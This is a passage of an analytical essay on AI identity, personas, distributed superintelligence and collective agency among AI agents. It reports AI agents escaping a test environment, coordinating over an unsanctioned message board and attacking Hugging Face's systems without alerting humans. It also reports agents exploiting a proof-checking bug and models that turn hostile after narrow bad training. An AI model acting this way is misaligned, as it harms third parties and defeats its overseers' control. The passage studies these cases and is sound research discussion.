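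Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has left out the KV cache. Even in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the pass that follows the first hundred tokens draws on 64,000 links to earlier calculations. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote any of the line. It then influenced each word until the line ended in "rabbit".

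This answer works well for a single reply but less well for a whole conversation. When a conversation moves to another server, the service usually rebuilds the cache by having the model read the transcript again, and Beckmann and Butlin say the result is almost identical. If so, the transcript and the weights together were enough to recover the plan, and Birch can reply that he named exactly these two things. Beckmann and Butlin would have to argue that carrying the calculations forward matters in itself, not only for the information they contain.

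Beckmann and Butlin also disagree with Chalmers about what happens when the service switches models. The new model can't use the old one's cache, so it has to process the transcript again. It may form different plans and might end the same line with "habit". They conclude that such a conversation has two successive partners, whereas Chalmers would count one thread.

Congdon objects that the idea of a single model is already doubtful, because a mixture of experts uses different weights for every token. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist token by token. Beckmann and Butlin reasonably reply that the attention layers, which consult the cache, are the same for every token, and that all the experts add their results to one shared stream of calculation. Switching experts is therefore a much smaller change than switching models.

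Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, doubts that this question has a correct answer. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) calls chatbots disembodied because they have no body in one place through which to interact continuously with a lasting physical world. A language model can pause between two tokens for any length of time without affecting the rest of its sentence, whereas a cook can't freeze while a pan boils, because the pan will keep boiling. GPT-6 Astra's burnt egg shows what happens when such a system has to work in a kitchen, where food keeps cooking while it pauses.

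Shanahan considers what a chatbot's "I" could refer to. If it says "I am still learning" and means that its developer may use the conversation for training, "I" must refer to more than the current conversation. But if a user complains about something it said in another window and it denies having said it, "I" can refer only to the current conversation. He thinks we can switch between these uses as the context requires, without assuming that either is the real self. A self confined to one conversation would be very unlike ours. It would be active only while the chatbot was answering a message, and anyone with the transcript could copy it, edit it or merge it with another.

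In the film *Her* (2013), the hero is shocked to learn that Samantha, the AI he loves, is holding 8,316 other conversations at the same time. Samantha knows about them all, whereas the instances of an ordinary chatbot have no access to one another's conversations. Shanahan deliberately leaves out systems that remember earlier conversations. Many chatbots can now do this, which makes them slightly more like Samantha, but their notes usually connect only one person's conversations.

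Whichever theory is right, what it takes to get rid of an AI depends on what people mean by "an AI". Deleting a transcript can end a thread. Shutting down one rack interrupts the conversations on it, but the service can continue them on another. Getting rid of V4-Pro altogether would mean erasing every copy of its weights, which anyone has been able to download since its release.

### Why the face is human

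People can recognise a chatbot's persona without settling where the chatbot is. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) starts from a LinkedIn post that strings together Claude's favourite phrases. Loi suggests that recognising Claude may be like recognising David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo, which doesn't require knowing who is playing. Nobody has yet tested whether people can recognise a persona when the chatbot's name and stock phrases are removed. If they can, someone attached to an AI companion may be attached mainly to its character. An update that changed the character could then feel like losing a friend, even if the conversation continued without a break.

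The persona is humanlike because of how developers make it. A model learning to predict human writing does better if it can infer what sort of person is writing, so it learns to play many characters. Developers then train it further until one of them, a helpful assistant, becomes the default. Anthropic even publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Because of this training, a chatbot running on 56 processors can answer thousands of people in the same friendly voice and call itself "I".

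People disagree about how deep this friendliness goes, and the best-known image of it is the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Shoggoths are huge, shapeless creatures that an older race bred as workers and that later rebelled. Their history is much like that of Čapek's robots, but they look nothing like humans. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of a language model as a shoggoth. It showed the model after further training as the same monster with a small smiley-face mask. The joke spread because it expressed a serious worry that training makes an alien thing polite but leaves the rest of it unchanged.

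This picture has some support. After only its first stage of training, a model has no fixed character and will continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's. Even after further training, Congdon points out, a chatbot's apparent beliefs change at once when a user tells it to play a villain. When a user tells it to act as a Python interpreter, a program that runs code, the assistant character seems to disappear.

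But several experiments that Beckmann and Butlin describe suggest that a persona, unlike a mask, affects more than the surface. In one, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code gave none. Another group trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then chose Hitler as a dinner guest. The training had probably moved the whole model towards an "evil" persona, because this was easier than learning one narrow habit.

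Researchers can also find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or flattery. Strengthening such a pattern makes the trait stronger in the model's answers. This works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the last ones, where one would expect a mask. In a further experiment, researchers tracked a pattern that reflects which tasks a model prefers. In the ordinary assistant, it responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, a message meant to trick people into giving away passwords. In the evil persona, it responded strongly to phishing. This measure showed no sign of a shoggoth with settled tastes of its own under both characters.

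These results suggest that the friendly character is more than a thin mask, but they aren't entirely reassuring. The same model can contain a helpful assistant and a villain, and a small amount of bad training can bring out the villain. Behind the friendly character, researchers have so far mostly found other characters from human writing. The villain, for example, sounds like the fictional AI Skynet when it says that it wishes for domination and that resistance is futile.

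However, the researchers were looking for characters. One team asked three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity across roles. This method is good at finding differences between roles but could easily miss any process in the models that has no human counterpart, because it is poor at finding anything that no role resembles.

### The buildings, chips and power

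A chatbot has no single location, but a running copy slows down if its processors are too far apart. V4-Pro may send a token's data to other processors and back in each of its 61 layers, for up to 122 trips per token. Suppose engineers divided the experts in every layer between New York and Dallas, about 2,200 kilometres apart. A signal takes roughly 11 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, so the trips alone could add more than 1.3 seconds to every token, and a reply of 300 tokens would take over six minutes. Giving each city half of the layers would cut this to two trips, or 22 milliseconds per token. That delay is tolerable, but it would still halve a typical speed of 50 tokens per second.

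Engineers put the processors that run one copy of a chatbot as close together as they can. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that Nvidia's GB300 racks, which join 72 processors with very fast links, ran V4-Pro better than any other system they tested. Machines with eight processors each, connected by a slower network, reached their limits much sooner. Two messages in the same conversation can be processed on opposite sides of a continent, but the copy that writes each reply is usually in one building and often in one rack.

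Each Nvidia B200 processor needs about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overheads, so the 56 processors in the Nvidia test would need about 120 kilowatts. By June 2026, software for the B200 could produce nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. At 50 tokens per second for each user, one megawatt could serve about 10,000 people at once, using about 100 watts per person, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Six weeks earlier, when DeepSeek released V4, the same processors and power supply could produce only 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt, so the whole gain came from better software.

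The weights don't depend on one company's chips either, since V4 also ran on processors from AMD and Huawei. It produced only one or two tokens per second on AMD's processors at first, slower than most people read, and engineers needed about a month to increase its output more than 100-fold.

Copying the model is much easier than finding somewhere to run it. 870 gigabytes take about two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Shan and colleagues could get the weights on the day of release like everyone else, but their GB300 machines were out of order. They couldn't test the model on that hardware until CoreWeave, which rents out processors, found them two spare racks.

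## Superintelligence as a collection of services

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a single model that answers questions about carpets, tax and homework. Before such models existed, it was reasonable to expect very capable AI to consist of thousands of separate programs, each good at one job. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for this in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. If Drexler was right, a superintelligence would be rather like an economy, with no single shape.

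### How services could add up to general ability

Most earlier writing on AI risk concerned *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning one system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. In the classic story, an AGI agent improves its own design, which makes it better at improving its design, until it surpasses everyone. Drexler objects that this story assumes the agent can do the work of a whole research laboratory without explaining how. Improving AI involves many different tasks, such as choosing a network design, preparing data and testing the result.

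In his alternative, AI will gradually automate the tasks that people do, including those involved in developing AI, and progress will speed up. By 2017, researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs, although people still decided where to search. On this account, the improvement happens across a laboratory's tools and staff, so no program has to rewrite itself.

The laboratory's products are services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, law and history, but it would use this knowledge only to translate a text, and its job would end when the translation was finished.

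A collection of services becomes general once it includes a service that develops new ones. Drexler remarks in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a January 2019 workshop, that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He also suggests that software could represent every request and every service as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tasks, and send each request to the service with the closest match. If no service were close enough, a slower service would build something new.

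### A factory built by services

Drexler works through the example of engineering design in general terms. The table applies his scheme to an invented case, a company that wants a factory to make 200,000 heat pumps a year.

| Service | Its task | The task ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Ask the managers what they want | They approve a plain description |
| Specification | Turn the description into requirements for output, cost, safety and noise | Every requirement is measurable |
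| Design | Propose many layouts | The computing budget runs out |
| Simulation | Run each layout through an imaginary year and score it | Every layout has a score |
| Criticism | Look for flaws in the best layouts, such as a blocked fire exit | It has filed its objections |
| Explanation | Present a few options with their costs and risks | The board chooses one |
| Construction | Order materials and schedule contractors and machines | The building passes inspection |
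| Monitoring | Compare the real factory with the simulation | The contract expires |

None of these services has the task of making as many heat pumps as possible, and none modifies itself. The company could replace the simulation service without changing the others, or buy designs from two rival suppliers and have a third criticise both. A shared library would keep parts of good designs for the next customer. Drexler sees finding out what people want as part of designing anything, so he doesn't regard the managers' involvement as a delay.

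Such a system would have no shape of its own. The interview service might have a friendly persona, but the others would have no reason to resemble a person. The services could all run in different data centres. The construction service could hire builders, robots or both to pour the concrete.

How the services behave depends heavily on how developers reward them. Suppose the design service can propose a layout that would earn $10 million a year, but an honest summary gives it only a 50% chance of approval. Another layout would earn $8 million, and a flattering summary gives it a 90% chance. If training rewards the service for what the company actually earns, it will favor the flattering proposal, which has an expected value of $7.2 million against $5 million. Drexler recommends rewarding advice for the result it would produce *if followed*. The service would then compare $10 million with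 $8 million, and would gain nothing by flattering the board. He admits that competition may undermine this approach, since customers may prefer the supplier with the more appealing advice.

Drexler didn't think a world of services would be safe. Criminals could use them, companies could make them addictive, and anyone with access to a good enough development service could ask it to build a dangerous AGI agent. He expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it. He hoped that by then people would already have superhuman advisers and security systems to help defend against it.

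### Why agents might beat services

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only advises people will lose to AI that acts. Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making the software infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

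Drexler accepts this for fast decisions such as guiding a missile, but not for strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose between them. In the factory example, suppose the project takes 100 weeks, including five for the board's deliberations. Replacing the board would save little time. But if AI made everything else ten times faster, the project would take 14.5 weeks, and the board would account for about a third of that. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as the services improve, even if it is weak at first.

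Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This is persuasive up to a point, but many of the choices Branwen lists take place inside a calculation, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. A program can make these choices very well while doing a bounded job. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect services to contain agents, which Drexler allows, but gives much less support for expecting agents with goals that never end.

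Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubts that the work can be divided so neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he uses the essay itself as an example, since writing it required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. People also use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so building those abilities into one system may be more efficient than duplicating them in a thousand services.

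Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the factory, somebody or something has to notice that a late delivery of steel makes a different layout better, and then restart half of the other services. A system that can do this for any project needs a broad understanding of the world and long-range plans, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler would presumably divide this overseer into services as well. Ngo replies that the question is then whether the divided version could keep up with a unified agent.

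They agree about one danger. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the owners may remove the executive, connect the services and tell the whole system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler told Ngo he considered this more relevant than other threat models.

### How Drexler's expectations have fared

Drexler was largely right about how AI would speed up AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AI that writes research code, tunes training settings, helps design chips and produces training data. These improvements go through laboratories and their staff. Developers still tend to train a model and then release it with fixed weights, so learning and doing the job remain separate, as Drexler expected.

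Drexler was wrong about generality. In 2019 he called it "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. At the time, different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French. By late 2026 one model could translate, write software and hold a conversation, and GPT-6 Astra could steer robots it had never trained on. Drexler has since conceded that he pictured specialised systems, and that language models weaken his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated.

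Some of these models do divide labour internally, as Drexler predicted. He cited an early example of a mixture of experts, the design V4-Pro uses, as evidence that systems learn to specialise. But these experts can't work on their own, so they are a poor substitute for the separate services he had in mind.

In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that AI development has moved in his direction. Systems with several components have become dominant, and developers put much effort into *orchestration*, in which one model assigns work to others. His *Orchestrating Intelligence* adds that even being a generalist has become a specialised role. Many products are organised this way, but Genewein and colleagues find that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the members are frequently the same general model with different instructions.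 Groups also tend to gain more from working in parallel than from expertise.

The factory's designer and critic might therefore be two instances of one model. They would still be separate services in Drexler's sense, but he expected much of the safety to come from rival systems checking each other's work. A critic with the same weights as the designer is likely to overlook some of the same flaws.

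Companies have also chosen to build agents, as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that users want agents and investors are excited about them. Drexler can fairly reply that most of these agents have a limited job and don't modify themselves, so they are closer to his services than to the agent in the classic story.

Drexler holds that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power or resources. But a task can have a clear end and still leave open what an agent will do to reach it. Genewein and colleagues point to incidents in which groups of agents given a set task and an automatic grader started to coordinate and found communication channels that nobody had intended to give them.

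### A patchwork of agents

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea of distributed intelligence in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability by itself. In their example of a financial report, one agent takes the request and divides it up, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results.

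Two developments could extend this to nearly every kind of task. Shared technical standards let agents from different companies find one another and exchange work, and the best models are expensive, which gives customers a reason to use cheaper specialists. The patchwork might also include people. If agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow expertise or physical jobs, as Claudius did to restock its fridge, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as AGI in a weaker sense.

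Their evidence is mostly economic reasoning and comparisons with companies and markets. They give no example of a network with general ability that its members lack, and a single agent with a search engine and a program for running code could now produce the financial report. Part of their case is also out of date. They cite a finding that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than three hours, but Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. As individual agents improve, customers have less need for a patchwork to get general ability, though price may still be a reason to use one.

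The warning about detection doesn't depend on the forecast. A laboratory can test a new model before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork of agents, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. The patchwork could become much more capable overnight if somebody introduced a better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest problems that groups of agents can solve, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

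They also propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design.** Agents would trade in a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit money that it would forfeit for harmful behaviour. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.
- **Agent safety.** Before entering, each agent would have to show that it resists manipulation and that authorised people can interrupt it.
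- **Monitoring.** Trained human overseers would watch for new kinds of failure, with the authority to intervene.
- **Regulation.** Laws would settle who is liable, require common standards and tax dangerous concentrations of computing power.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently missed one attack in ten, one attack in 10,000 would get past them all. If all four relied on the same model and missed the same attacks, one in ten would get through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' failures need to be largely uncorrelated. But they also see using copies of one model as an advantage for coordination, and those copies could all miss the same attacks.

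Another problem with the controlled market is leakage. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so is also a possible way out. People could approve the important actions, but a large market might produce far more requests than they could read. A patchwork that grew on the open internet would be outside the controlled market from the start.

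### Intelligence that grows like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow like a city, through the interactions of billions of people and eventually trillions of agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a different part and merge the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same, so the group would expand when the problem required more copies and shrink afterwards.

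The historical argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of cooperating. Language let people build on what previous generations had learned, and writing let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they made possible.

They also cite experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning often reads like a debate in which different voices raise objections and check one another's claims. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Other models began to reason this way more often during training that rewarded only correct answers.

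This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it is weaker support for the comparison with a city, because the whole debate takes place in one instance of one model. If a single system can produce its own critics, a developer might have less need for a society of separate agents. Humans had to cooperate partly because they couldn't enlarge or copy a brain, so the history doesn't rule out a single dominant mind either.

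Evans and colleagues want safeguards modelled on institutions. They compare today's training methods, in which people reward or correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that these methods can work for billions of agents. A court relies on the defined roles of judge, lawyer and jury rather than on the personal virtue of everyone in it. In the same way, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments of a government agency.

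The proposal has a practical advantage, since government staff with spreadsheets probably can't supervise thousands of automated traders. However, Evans and colleagues also say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role. Identity matters a great deal in a human court, where a judge has to withdraw from a relative's case. If the auditor and the hiring software ran on the same model, the audit would involve a conflict of interest, however the two roles were defined.

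### Collectives as one of four routes

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. Several could happen at once. They also set an unusually high bar for superintelligence, which should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in no more than a tenth of the time. One such system could consist of millions of instances.

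Groups of AI models might become superhuman even if individual models stopped improving at roughly human level, because far more instances could run at once. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. If the trend lasted a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. For every instance that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people.

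Groups of AIs would have some advantages over groups of people. A company needs layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to everyone, but an AI in that position more or less could. Experience is also easier to share, since developers can train one specialist and copy it as often as they like.

What the extra members would add is much less certain. Human groups benefit when their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether many copies of one model can produce a similar effect. A million copies could read every paper on heat pumps in an afternoon, but they might all share a mistaken assumption that an outsider would have questioned.

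Their report suggests fewer safeguards than *Distributional AGI Safety*, although Franklin worked on both. It mentions licences for the largest systems, tests before release and compulsory reporting of incidents, and it recommends giving agents ways to report one another. In one experiment it describes, agents at a simulated mathematics conference learned to exploit a bug in the program that checked their proofs. Some of the others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or call in a human. A reporting system would need protection against agents that persuaded the informants to change their minds.

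### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms superintelligence could take. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better across many general fields than anything that exists today. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

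Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence could include companies, which he had earlier excluded. Existing institutions still don't qualify, and Bostrom says that even a 50% increase in the world's population would not be enough. CAIS, the patchwork and the city that Evans and colleagues describe would count as collective superintelligences if they became capable enough. The groups that Genewein and colleagues describe could combine collective intelligence with speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines all three forms in his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

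The forms would be good at different things. A speed superintelligence could do ten years of design work on the heat pump factory in a week, although the concrete would not set any faster. A collective could test thousands of layouts at once, because that work is easy to divide. A quality superintelligence might think of a way to heat houses that made the factory unnecessary, which ordinary engineers might not think of, however many there were. Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually develop the other two, so these differences might not last.

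None of the forms of superintelligence guarantees that the world would contain only one powerful actor. Speed and quality superintelligence come closest because each describes a single intellect, but a company could run thousands of copies of that intellect for customers who want opposite things. The company could also use the system only to answer questions, without giving it a goal of its own.

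A collective can range from a market, which nobody directs, to a firm whose members carry out one plan. Bostrom allows that a sufficiently integrated collective could become a single intellect. Someone inspecting the hardware might not be able to see the change, because a million agents could switch from competing for work to pursuing a shared plan while running the same weights on the same processors.

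## When many AI agents act as one

An observer has to judge whether a group of agents is acting as one by its behaviour. People already do this with countries and companies. A newspaper that reports what France wants from a trade deal treats millions of people as one actor, which is useful if it helps readers guess what France will do next.

### A test for collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this habit into a definition. A group is a *collective agent* if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The predictions must also hold when circumstances change. Otherwise a stone could count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, since that description fits anything the stone does and so predicts nothing specific.

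Many philosophers add further conditions, such as that members share intentions and keep one another's plans in mind. The behavioural definition is easier to apply to AI because nobody has to settle whether the agents have intentions. It also doesn't require a leader, so a school of fish avoiding a predator could qualify.

The smallest example in the paper is a common design for learning programs that combines an actor and a critic. The actor always picks the option that the critic scores highest. The critic only adjusts its scores to make them more accurate. Suppose such a pair sends lorries along a coastal road or a mountain road, and its designers reward it for parcels that arrive on time. On a normal day, 80 parcels arrive on time by the coast and 60 by the mountains. The critic learns to predict these numbers, so the actor picks the coast. Then a landslide cuts the coastal figure to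 40. The critic corrects its scores, and the actor switches to the mountains.

Neither part has the goal of delivering parcels on time, but someone who treated the pair as a single agent with that goal would have predicted both choices. If the critic stopped learning, the lorries would keep taking the coastal road after the landslide, and treating the pair as an agent with that goal would predict the wrong route.

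The actor and critic together can also have incentives that neither has alone. If we analyze either part separately, we find no reason for it to interfere with road conditions, but an agent whose goal is to deliver parcels on time would gain from keeping other traffic away. Drexler's separate services have the same problem, because they would be safer than a single agent only as long as they didn't combine into one.

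A group can be a collective agent to a greater or lesser degree. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They then changed how much the citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with those of a forecast of no change.

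| Voting rule | Error when each country counts as one agent | Error of the simple forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% smaller |
| The median vote decides | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% smaller |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% larger |

The citizens were the same under every rule, so the voting rule determined how much a country behaved like one agent. Under the last rule, a different person's wishes could count each time, so there was no stable national goal on which to base predictions. The simulation was a favourable case because the citizens' preferences had the same mathematical form that the researchers assumed for the countries. The researchers discuss groups of language models only as a future application.

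Collective agency is different from *collective intelligence*, a group's ability to achieve things that no member could achieve alone. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess can be very accurate, even though its members aren't trying to do anything together.

### Moltbook and the Superminds Test

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It hosts more than two million agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a large society would develop collective intelligence without anyone organising it. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users, posted tasks and didn't steer the discussions that followed.

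The tasks came in three tiers, and each tier relied on the abilities in the one below it. At the top, the agents had to solve very difficult exam questions together. In the middle, they had to combine facts from several comments to solve a school maths problem, such as how many points a basketball player scored over four years. At the bottom, they only had to read the last number in a thread and write the next one.

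| Tier | Posts | Posts with an outside reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 35 | 3 threads reached the right answer |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments continued the count correctly |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power Moltbook agents, correctly answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions on their own. The society correctly answered 0.14%. This comparison is harsh on the society because the researchers asked the two models directly, while no Moltbook agent had to answer. On the 35 questions that drew replies, the threads got three right, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude. The society still did worse than either model alone, but 35 questions is a small sample.

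The discussions were not much use as hints either. When Li and colleagues removed explicit answers from the threads and showed the rest to nine models, three did better on the questions, five did worse and one did the same. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents had too little contact with one another, and that it was too shallow. The maths problems support this explanation best. Twelve of the comments attempted a solution and 11 were correct, so the agents could combine other people's facts when they tried, but mostly they didn't try. The same pattern appeared across the platform, where even the most popular posts, with nearly ten different repliers, had hardly any back-and-forth.

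The Superminds Test measures intelligence rather than agency, but its results are evidence against both. If a new post barely changes what the other agents do, there is little behaviour that a common goal could predict. The agents could have shared some other goal, but their many generic and off-topic replies don't suggest one.

### How the July 2026 agents organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a shared message board. They exchanged more than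 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had a common aim because many of them had the same problem. Each had a task from a cybersecurity test, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A general way of getting a passing score would help every agent in this position, so they looked for one together.

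An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board with a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research.

The successor decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it "the new boss", which exaggerates its control. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share started at around 20% and fell to 5% two days later. Its influence was wider than these figures suggest, because agents often passed on parts of their work. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received an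 assignment that originated with the successor. When the group turned to Hugging Face, other agents became the main coordinators and gave the rest separate "lanes" to work in.

The agents developed rules as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because the team allowed only the owner to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed. The owner later returned and thanked it.

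Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally posted under somebody else's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 published the keys needed for these checks, although one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

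Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Recruiters sought volunteers among agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. Another promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it seems to have given in. Not every agent put the group first. The one that had proposed a new kind of experiment called off its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

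Outright refusals were rare. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it continued with the attack. An agent that wanted to email a person for access to some data asked the group first. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate an outsider, and the first agent obeyed. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

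Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the leading coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the system of signatures the group had developed.

### Limits of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to the paper, OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity, and their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the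 message board.

There was too much text for people to read in six days, so most of the analysis was done by AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and warns that their summaries may exaggerate how well the attacking group coordinated. That would make the group look more like a single actor than it was.

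OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and it let METR quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's own account does little to fill the gap. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes that account for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside assessment covered only one part of the incident. These omissions weaken claims about the agents' motives more than claims about who sent what to whom, because METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

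### What separated the two cases

A good explanation for the difference is that the July agents had a reason to read one another's messages. An agent with an impossible task needed help, and others on the board had the same problem. A Moltbook agent gained nothing by answering a stranger's exam question. About 25,000 of the July messages were for particular agents, and many led to long exchanges. Size can't explain the difference, because Moltbook had more than a thousand times as many agents.

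The July agents also had time, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among helpers through an official tool, and it discovered afterwards that some had also learned to use improvised channels. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. The research model therefore already tended to look for partners before the test, so the group formed less spontaneously than it first appears.

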